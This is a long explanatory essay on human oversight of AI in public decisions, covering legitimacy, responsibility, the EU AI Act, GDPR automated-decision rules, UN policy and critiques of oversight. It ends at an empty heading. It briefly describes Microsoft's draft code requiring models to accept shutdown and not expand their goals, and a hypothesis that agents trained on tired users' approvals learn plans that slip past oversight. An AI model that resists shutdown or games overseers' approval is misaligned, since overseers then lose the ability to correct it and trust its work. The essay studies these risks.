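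Democracies already let unelected people decide many trade-offs. Central banks set interest rates, which can help savers at the expense of borrowers. Formulas distribute money among schools without a vote on each school. If voters can remove the politicians who set up these arrangements, they can also remove the council that bought an AI system.

Defenders of the argument can accept most of this. Lawmakers give a central bank its goal, question its governor and can change its mandate. A council can likewise publish a formula, vote on the weights and amend them next year. Legitimacy therefore requires that people whom the residents can remove settle the trade-off, explain it and be able to revise it, but not that a person approve every repair order. A scoring system with a w that the council voted on meets this requirement, but a chatbot that divides the budget does not, unless the councillors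 can state the trade-off behind its allocation and defend it as their own.

The argument applies equally to people and machines. The analyst who picked w = 0.6 without telling anyone had no more authority to do so than a chatbot would have had. The argument barely applies to private choices, such as a patient's decision between two treatments, which involve no public power.

### The responsibility gap

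Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could foresee and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that in such cases we may not be able to fairly hold anyone responsible.

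Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers did not choose the target, the commander's orders did not determine it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and that armies therefore should not use these weapons.

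In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that would close the gap. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts around it and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

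Neither condition requires a person in the loop, and adding one does not guarantee that either is met. Suppose the council cares about how many people travel, but the software counts vehicles. The system then fails to track the council's reasons, however carefully an official checks the output. Tracing also fails, because neither the official nor the analyst understood enough to answer for the choice of Road A. The city can fix both problems in how it sets up the system, well before anyone signs a repair order.

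### The person who knowingly delegates

People often delegate decisions and remain responsible for them. In a 2015 reply to Sparrow, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Similarly, a council that knows an AI system will sometimes act unexpectedly, and uses it anyway, has chosen to take that risk. UNESCO's paragraph 36 partly supports this view, since it allows people to cede control in limited contexts while remaining responsible.

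The objection is clearly right about compensation, since a law can make the council pay for every error, foreseen or not. Blame is more difficult, because volunteering for it does not make it deserved. If a father offered to serve his son's prison sentence, few people would think justice had been done. But the council may deserve blame for choosing the system carelessly. If it chose carefully and something unforeseeable still went wrong, perhaps nobody is to blame. Such responsibility gaps existed long before AI, as when a well-maintained bridge collapses in an earthquake.

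Someone who hands over a decision may therefore remain responsible for it, depending largely on what they knew about the choice. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. One candidate policy ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once someone adopts such a policy, an algorithm can rank the patients for each liver automatically. The researchers recorded how each policy affected total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the share of transplants that went to the sickest patients. They left the choice among the efficient policies to policymakers.

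A person who picks a policy from that list delegates many life-and-death rankings, but she knows what trade-offs she has made. It is hard to see how approving each ranking herself would make her more responsible.

A council that tells a chatbot to divide the road budget fairly also knows it is delegating. When families behind Road B ask why the commuters came first, the council can explain why it trusted the chatbot, but that doesn't answer their question. It could ask the chatbot for reasons and adopt them. If the councillors examine those reasons and are willing to defend them, they have made the value choice themselves, though late. Councillors who just read the reasons out remain formally responsible for a trade-off they never considered.

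Ministers rely on civil servants in much the same way, and few people object. But a civil servant shares the responsibility. The minister can question her about the trade-off and dismiss her if she made it badly.

Officials also have less freedom to delegate than private individuals. A person can let an app choose his holiday because he bears the consequences himself, but a councillor holds power on behalf of other people. Courts in common-law countries generally presume that officials may not delegate a power the law gave them unless the law allows it. Even if a councillor accepts the blame for a decision she delegated, residents can still object that they never agreed to the delegation.

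The delegation objection therefore succeeds against a rule that a person must make every value-laden decision individually, but it is much weaker against a rule that people must know what trade-off they are delegating and be able to take it back.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity concerns the person a decision affects. It holds that everyone has a worth that no set of data captures, and that whoever makes a grave decision about a person should be able to recognise that worth. On this view, because a machine cannot recognise it, letting a machine decide treats the person as an object, even if the result is correct.

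UN bodies have applied this argument mainly to killing. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. UNESCO's Recommendation applies the idea more widely and says that people who interact with AI systems should never be objectified.

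The Holy See has extended this argument to human choice in general. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that people must keep proper control over the choices AI programs make, and that "human dignity itself depends on it". He drew nearly the same distinction as Weizenbaum but swapped the terms, saying that machines make technical choices between possibilities, whereas people can decide in their hearts. The United Nations' *What does it mean to be human* records that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state, warned against "an increase in means without a growth in humanity" at a UN event in autumn 2026. His warning concerns priorities and does not specify which decisions people should keep.

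People can fail to recognise each other's worth too. A clerk who rejects 200 benefit claims in a morning may not think about a single claimant. A patient with a treatable tumour may care far more about having it found, whether by a person or an AI, than about being seen as a person. The usual reply is that the clerk could have stopped to think, and that a claimant's plea can move a clerk to refuse to apply a cruel rule. This reply carries some weight where officials have discretion, but very little where the rules allow none.

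Dignity is a weaker guide to budgets, because choosing w does not judge any particular person. Neither the commuters nor the families behind Road B can easily complain that a machine has treated them as objects. Francis's broader version fits better, because a city that let software set its priorities would give up some of its residents' power to shape their own lives. But this argument is close to the one about legitimacy.

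### Advice before the decision

Most AI systems in public offices advise a person who formally makes the decision. If the five arguments applied only to final decisions, that person could satisfy all of them just by signing off on the AI's advice.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, explains why that would not be enough. Institutions that use AI define what a decision is about before anyone makes it. They turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big, irrevocable decisions. A person can opt for a future, knowing what she is giving up, or drift into it through small steps. AI advice can make drifting look like opting, because someone who accepts the first item on a ranked list appears to have chosen it.

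Ji gives the example of a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reorganising the junior jobs that the degree used to lead to. An employment forecast would help the student but could not settle what kind of working life is worth wanting. Ji asks designers to state what a system cannot know, which values it assumes and which alternatives it makes less visible. Ji also argues that most research on human oversight focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the people the decision affects.

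The arguments for reserving value choices to people apply more strongly to some kinds of advice than to others. Weizenbaum mainly objected to replacing human judgement, so on his argument a traffic forecast would be acceptable and a recommended w would be doubtful. Chang's argument applies directly to advice that ranks options that are on a par, but not to advice that identifies the choice as hard. Advice weakens both responsibility and legitimacy when the person who signs the decision cannot tell what trade-off the advice contains. The dignity argument, at least in Heyns's version, is mostly about who makes the final decision.

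Human advisers also frame decisions. A finance director who brings three options to the council has already rejected a dozen. Objecting to all influence on value choices would mean objecting to the finance director's too, so the most defensible objection is a narrower one, to advice that settles a trade-off without showing it. An AI system could then still forecast what each repair would do, list options that the staff had missed and show how the ranking changes with w. It could also argue for Road A if the council saw the case for B as well. This assumes that councillors can hear a persuasive recommendation and still apply their own values, which experiments would need to test.

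### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft adopted part of this position in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft reflects growing industry concern about keeping powerful AI under human control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft aims for meaningful human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

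Microsoft's draft code puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence or unchecked autonomy, Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. Models must accept correction, modification and complete shutdown by authorised people. They must keep their reasoning visible, stay within the bounds that operators set and never expand their own goals. Any AI agents they pass work to must follow rules at least as strict. Deccan Chronicle reports that a model that breaks the code has failed, even if it finishes the task. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and intends the revised code to guide model development from 2027.

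People can control a model and still leave a value choice to it. A model could obey every rule in Gibson's account and still choose Road A, if the city had asked it to choose. The rules keep people in control of the system but let them decide whether to use that control. The requirement to keep reasoning visible could help a council find the trade-off in a recommendation, but only if somebody reads the reasoning.

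The code also contains value choices. It sets red lines that neither users nor operators can override, such as a ban on helping with cyberattacks. Few people would object to that ban. Still, Microsoft chose the red lines, and the public had six weeks to comment on them but no vote.

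## The case for oversight by procedure, and how organisations apply it

A council that lets AI do the calculating still needs a way to ensure that a person considers the trade-off. Regulators and many designers of oversight think an organisation can do this in much the same way as it keeps sound accounts. It assigns the judgement to a particular person, gives that person the information, time and power to exercise it, and records what they did so that someone else can check. Good decisions then depend less on the conscience of whoever is on duty.

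Surgical teams count their swabs before they close a wound, however good the surgeon is. Supporters of oversight by procedure hope it can similarly make decisions with AI less dependent on individual skill. Unlike a swab count, though, w has no correct value, so it matters which kind of decision a procedure was designed for.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that these systems include AI inside products that fall under EU safety law and stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

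Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The safeguards must match the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. In the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar means.

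The provider's duty on automation bias covers only awareness, and an official can read a warning about the bias and still follow the ranking. Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly and, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes. If a recruiter has only 40 seconds for each application because of a deadline her employer set, the software company can do little about it.

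Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties and does not mention automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may pose a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a system that they find is missing from the EU's database. Beyond this, deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources.

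Neither article settles who should choose the values built into a system. The person who oversees hiring software must be able to override its score for one applicant, but nobody has to let her change how much adaptability counts towards the score. The closest rule is in Article 26, which requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If road-ranking software were high-risk, a city might break this rule by counting vehicles when it cared about passengers, but it would not break it by leaving w at 0.6 without thinking about it, because a weight is not input data.

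Road-ranking software is probably not high-risk. Annex III's public services entry covers systems that assess whether individuals qualify for benefits and services, and its road traffic entry covers safety components.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Some authorities are preparing in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, for example, has published a guideline on Article 14.

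### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, so regulators and courts have had years to work out what counts as a human decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour.

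Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example. The organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

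Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a bank could have an employee approve every automated decision without reviewing it. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities therefore said that the involvement must be meaningful and not a token review.

A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to meet their payments, but it does not lend money. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered its scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person, as the law firm Michalsons reports. Verfassungsblog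 (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the German judges' description of lending, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court was also concerned that if only the bank's step counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency that knew how the score worked.

According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

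After SCHUFA, whether a decision counts as automated depends on how far the score determines what the person at the end of the process does. The court did not set a percentage, so a lender that departs from the score in one case out of ten cannot be sure whether its decisions count as automated. By the same reasoning, the city chose Road A when the analyst set w. However, Article 22 protects individuals only against decisions about them, so a family behind Road B could not use it to contest a repair plan based on a ranking of roads.

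In a later ruling, case C-203/22 of February 2025, the CJEU held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put its claim before the competent authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. Telling a council the value of w at which the ranking flips would be a similar kind of explanation, though it would show the effect of changing the council's priorities rather than a person's data.

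Records matter when a company and a regulator disagree about whether anyone reviewed a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, writes Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. A dated note from whoever reviewed each account would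 settle much of that dispute, though it would not show how careful the reviews were.

Lawmakers disagree about how strict the rule should be. Since February 2026 the UK has permitted significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, except decisions that involve especially sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR through a separate Digital Omnibus. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the main changes to the article, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 and will now negotiate the final text, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

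### Organisation, technology and operator

Requiring an overseer to have "competence" and "authority" is easier than creating the conditions for them. The 2025 paper on human oversight from the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is more practical, though it does not state an official policy position. It groups its measures into those for the organisation, the technology and the operator (the person who supervises the system).

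Organisations should give operators stable jobs, training and enough time. Time matters because judgement takes longer than recognition. In an example from the EDPS, an operator looking at a photograph of a driver can confirm that someone is driving more quickly than they can judge whether the driver is committing an offence. Operators also need to know that overriding the system will not harm their careers, and that managers will not blame them for faults in its design.

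Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what happens without such conditions. Between 2016 and 2019, it sent debt notices to welfare recipients after comparing their reported incomes with tax data. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them. But management's targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

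The EDPS wants training to include real examples of system failures. Operators might also record their own view before they see the system's, at least when there is no hurry. They need criteria for judging decisions that have no objectively correct answer, but writing those criteria is itself a value choice. Whoever writes a manual telling reviewers to favour the neediest district has already made much of the decision for them. That is legitimate if the council wrote the instruction, but less so if the software vendor did.

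On technology, the paper favours models that people can follow step by step, such as decision trees, over opaque ones that need a separate explanation. Explanations can help reviewers think, but they can also make people trust a system too much. Even the colour of a result on the screen may encourage people to accept it hastily. The road formula would do well by the paper's standard because it is as transparent as any model could be. The official still could not see the trade-off, because nobody displayed the weight.

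Operators should have expertise and what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing risk and considering everyone the system affects. Requiring such intentions excludes a manager who welcomes unfair results because they are profitable. It helps less with Roads A and B, since two conscientious officials could consider all the residents and still choose differently.

The EDPS also describes ways to check the operators:

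- External auditors can measure how often staff follow the system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its recommendation in 95% of cases.
- Where there are too many decisions to review, staff can examine a sample. They usually find errors only after the decision has taken effect, and cases outside the sample may go unnoticed.
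- A second person can review the first person's decision, or both can decide separately without seeing each other's answer. Separate decisions are better protected against one person influencing the other.
- Managers can test attention. Software at security checkpoints inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners whether they spotted them.

Most of these checks are better at catching errors than at examining value judgements. A manager could slip a false traffic count into the road data to see whether the official notices, but could not do the same with a weight, because a weight expresses a priority and is not true or false. Auditors can count how often officials depart from a ranking, but that figure alone does not show whether the officials agree with the ranking's priorities or have never thought about them. Separate decisions are more promising, because two people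 who set weights independently will find out whether they disagree.

The paper also presents a proposal by Johann Laux, one of the two researchers who studied automation bias in the AI Act, to build distrust into institutions. Organisations would justify each system in a report that includes its goals. Overseers would serve limited terms, decide collectively and have narrow mandates. Organisations would publish how the oversight works, along with any test results, and people could challenge it in court. Of the measures the paper describes, the report that includes the system's goals is the most natural place for someone to explain a weight.

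### The UN model policy

UN organisations write their own internal rules on AI. To help them apply the UN system's 2022 principles, the UN's High-Level Committee on Management adopted a framework for a model policy in 2024. UN CEB (2025), the committee's parent board of UN chief executives, says the framework sets minimum standards, such as mandatory risk assessments, but lets each organisation adapt its policy to its own needs. The model is voluntary, so the minimum standards apply only to organisations that adopt them.

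Under the policy, an entity places each AI system at one of four risk levels. The entity has a responsible official, and its head becomes involved at the highest risk level. The policy calls for a review at least every 24 months.

The UN toolbox for cities also uses tiers, in a traffic-light approach. The AI Act instead relies mainly on a list of fields. A list is predictable, but it misses anything left off it. Assessing each system separately can catch unusual cases, but it depends on the assessor, who has to judge the risk before anyone has seen the system work. Tiers make sense because nobody can examine every transcription tool as closely as a system that allocates housing. However, a system placed in too low a tier will probably escape the scrutiny that would have revealed the mistake.

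Other UN staff judge programmes afterwards. The United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of the UN's evaluation offices, has its own ethical principles for using AI in evaluations. An evaluator might let AI sort a thousand interviews but should be personally responsible for the conclusions. Those conclusions depend on values too. A clinic programme that reached many people cheaply but left out the poorest district may be a success by one standard and a failure by another.

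### Ranking three districts

A UN entity might, for example, be able to afford to build clinics in only one of three districts, here called Upland, Midland and Coast. An AI system scores each district from 0 to 1 on need (how bad residents' access to health care is), reach (how many people each dollar would serve) and delivery (how likely the entity is to finish on time).

| District | Need | Reach | Delivery |
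|---|---|---|---|
| Upland | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Midland | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Coast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Let n be the weight on need, and let reach and delivery share the remainder equally:

Upland = 0.9n + 0.35(1 − n) = 0.35 + 0.55n

Midland = 0.65n + 0.7(1 − n) = 0.7 − 0.05n

Coast = 0.3n + 0.9(1 − n) = 0.9 − 0.6n

Coast comes first when n is below about 0.36, Midland between 0.36 and 0.58, and Upland above 0.58. By default, the software weights all three criteria equally, so n is one third and Coast scores 0.70, Midland 0.68 and Upland 0.53. Reach and delivery both favour places that are easy to serve, so equal weights, which may look neutral, give ease two thirds of the total.

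The procedure starts with a risk assessment, in which staff examine what could go wrong, such as outdated surveys or a breach of privacy. They might assign a low risk level because the system uses figures about districts and makes no decisions about named patients. An ordinary search for faults would not prompt them to try other weights. If they tried a few, they would find that each district can come first, which is a good reason to assign a higher level.

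The responsible official, who comes next, could ask why need counts for only a third and take the question to whoever controls the budget. Whether she does depends on her job description. If it makes her responsible for the "safe and accurate operation" of the system, she will reasonably concentrate on the data.

A system assessed at the highest level goes to the head of the entity, who has the authority to set the weights or put them to the governing body. But the head might simply approve the system based on a two-page summary, and may never hear of a system assessed at a lower level.

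The system then ranks the districts, and a programme officer checks the result. Her check can change the outcome. Suppose she finds that the survey counted some coastal villages twice and that Coast's reach is really 0.84. Coast's score then falls to 0.680, just behind Midland's 0.683, and the clinics go to Midland instead. But no plausible correction of this kind would put Upland first while the weights stay equal. She has the power to override the ranking, as the 2022 principles require, but she would need a reason to prefer Upland, and she cannot learn the entity's priorities from the procedure.

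A review follows within 24 months. It could revisit the weights for the next round of investment, especially if someone compares the districts that have gained with those that have not. But the entity may have built the first clinics by then.

| Step | What someone has to do | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Choose one of four levels | None, unless staff test other weights |
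| Responsible official | Answer for the system | Depends on her mandate |
| Head of the entity, at the highest level | Consider the system | Can set them or refer them to the governing body, but need not |
| Check and possible override | Examine the ranking | None; checks the output |
| Review, at least every 24 months | Look at the system again | Can change them for later rounds |

None of these steps by itself requires anyone to choose the weights. The earlier steps give people a chance to do so, but the programme officer checks only the output. Because the model policy is adaptable, an entity could add a rule that nobody runs the ranking until the body responsible for the budget has adopted the weights and seen where changing them would change the winner. Two senior staff could first choose weights separately. If one sets need at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, the first has chosen Coast and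 the second Upland, and the governing body can discuss that specific disagreement.

The districts have no part in this sequence. Under the cities toolbox, a higher-impact classification would make consultation mandatory, so people from Upland could argue for a higher n. The UN entity could also adopt that rule.

### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say that procedures of this kind produce paperwork instead of judgement, and some evidence from within the compliance profession supports them. According to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to show how they meet Article 26's oversight duty often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart does not show whether the overseer has ever changed anything.

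Defenders reply that such a team has not followed the procedure, because Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support, and a chart is not evidence of any of them. Likewise, a bank whose staff approve every score is still subject to Article 22 of the GDPR. This is a good legal answer, but it is too convenient as a claim about what procedures achieve, because any failure can be explained by saying that somebody did not follow the procedure. If most organisations end up with only a chart, the rule is partly at fault.

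A better reply is that without a procedure, officials still sign rankings in a hurry, but nobody has to give them time and no log shows what they did. The auditors of VioGén could report that police accepted 95% of its recommendations only because someone could compare the recommendations with the officers' decisions. The figure does not prove that the officers were careless, since the recommendations may have been good, but it can help a police chief decide where to look. Records also make it harder to blame a junior employee for a target that her managers set.

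Supporters also accept that oversight has limits. The EDPS paper acknowledges that human oversight cannot repair a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and that relying on reviewers can make such a system look legitimate. It calls for public evaluation and approval before deployment, and for bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. Keeping such systems out of use would remove the worst counterexamples to the case for oversight, but it makes the success of oversight depend on decisions that other people make earlier. Whether the measures for reviewers work has to be tested by experiment.

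The charge is harder to answer for value-laden decisions, because an organisation could follow every rule in good faith and still never discuss its priorities. Supporters can respond by adding questions about priorities to the procedure. A form could ask who set the weights, why, and what weights would put a different district first. A hurried official could write "default settings", but an auditor would then know that nobody had chosen the weights.

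## The case that required oversight gives false assurance

An organisation accused of box-ticking could follow the rule requiring oversight better, but other critics object to the rule itself. They argue that people cannot supervise AI in the way that laws and guidance expect, and that a duty to supervise it makes bad systems easier to adopt.

### Forty-one policies

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's output, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

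Green makes two claims about policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people are unable to do what the policies require, since they tend to miss an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. Second, because the policies still treat human review as a safeguard, agencies can feel justified in adopting flawed systems, and both agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm. In comments to the Financial Times about Gmail's spam protection, reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he added that overseers have many cases and little time, and that people may not be good at deciding which accounts to ban in the first place.

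The Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates how a human reviewer can make a system acceptable. The defendant objected that the judge had sentenced him using COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending by a method its vendor keeps secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores if the score did not determine the sentence and the judge received written warnings about its limits. The court did not test whether the warnings change how judges treat the scores.

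### Bainbridge's irony

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gives a reason to think that the reviewer's job is impossible, not just hard. It discusses factories and cockpits where a machine does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave people to watch the machine and do the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

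Each of these leftover tasks depends on abilities that the automation removes. Manual skill fades without use, yet operators usually have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual to control. They also need a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get this sense, but there is no time for that in an emergency. When little happens on a screen, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

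Bainbridge thought a worse problem with monitoring was that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if it considers more factors than he can, and does so faster. The person can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable", even though the computer may have been installed because his judgement was not good enough.

This argument applies better to forecasts than to values. An official cannot recompute a traffic model with hundreds of variables, but she can judge whether 0.6 is an acceptable weight on traffic if someone shows it to her. Loss of skill is a more serious threat. After five years of approving rankings, she will have had little practice in weighing one district's claims against another's.

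Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also proposed that computers make decisions at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are less hopeful about such remedies. They apply her idea, that a solution can make the problem worse, to their own field's reliance on training, procedures and design.

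### Does overseeing AI agents wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the irony to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent receives a stream of approval requests, along with plans and logs that appear faster than anyone can read them. Tired users start approving by habit. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also become worse at recognising when it is wrong.

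The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may count a user's approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If tired people approve whatever is short and confident, the training will reward plans that are easy to skim.

The evidence supports parts of this case better than the whole. Much of it concerns people who use AI to write or program, rather than people whose job is to oversee AI, and some of it is users' own reports of losing concentration. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. That difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

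The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, makes the related argument that better AI can weaken oversight. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually loses the instinct for spotting a strategic omission. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers and later missed even obvious errors.

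Results can improve even when oversight weakens, though. Suppose an AI system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving errors in 2.5% of cases. If a better system errs in 0.5% of cases and its out-of-practice reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors, errors remain in only 0.45%. This argument fails if the remaining errors are much more harmful, and it does not apply to a choice of weights, which has no error rate.

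### Humanwashing

Advertising human review is misleading if the reviewer achieves little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green its products are. Humanwashing means using such language to present an AI system as favourably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks.

They think the metaphor is part of the problem. Early engineers drew an actual loop for remotely controlled machines, in which sensor readings travelled to a person and the person's instructions travelled back to the machine. A system that screens loan applications has no such return path. In ordinary speech, a colleague who is "in the loop" receives information but usually does not have to act on it. A company can therefore use the same phrase for a person who controls a system and for one who only hears about it.

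The law can give companies a reason to blur this difference. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. The GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions creates a similar incentive, although the SCHUFA ruling has weakened it.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and whether any research demonstrates it. This is a sensible test for a buyer, but a lack of research does not prove that a reviewer is useless. Wilson and colleagues also do not measure how common humanwashing is.

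It is also unclear whom the phrase reassures. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites research suggesting that the mere presence of human oversight may not make people regard a system as fairer. If so, the false assurance may mainly affect the managers and lawmakers who approve systems.

### The nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident they may have had little control over, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

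One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a recurring blockage that helped start the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

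In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. A prosecutor later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which Bainbridge had described in 1983 as humanly impossible.

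Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents were publicized only after months of investigation. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly where an accident attracts immediate attention and it seems the operator could have prevented it.

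Elish's accident histories show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Elish's claim concerns shared control, so experiments on teams are the closest test. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people shifted responsibility for a joint failure onto the human member, even when that meant blaming themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated drone while an AI system limited their choices to six, four, two or one. Participants with one choice held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with six did.

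The official who approved Road A is in a similar position. If families behind Road B protest, the mayor can truthfully reply that a qualified person reviewed the decision. There is no software fault to investigate, and the official's signature is the only human act on record.

### The people without a choice

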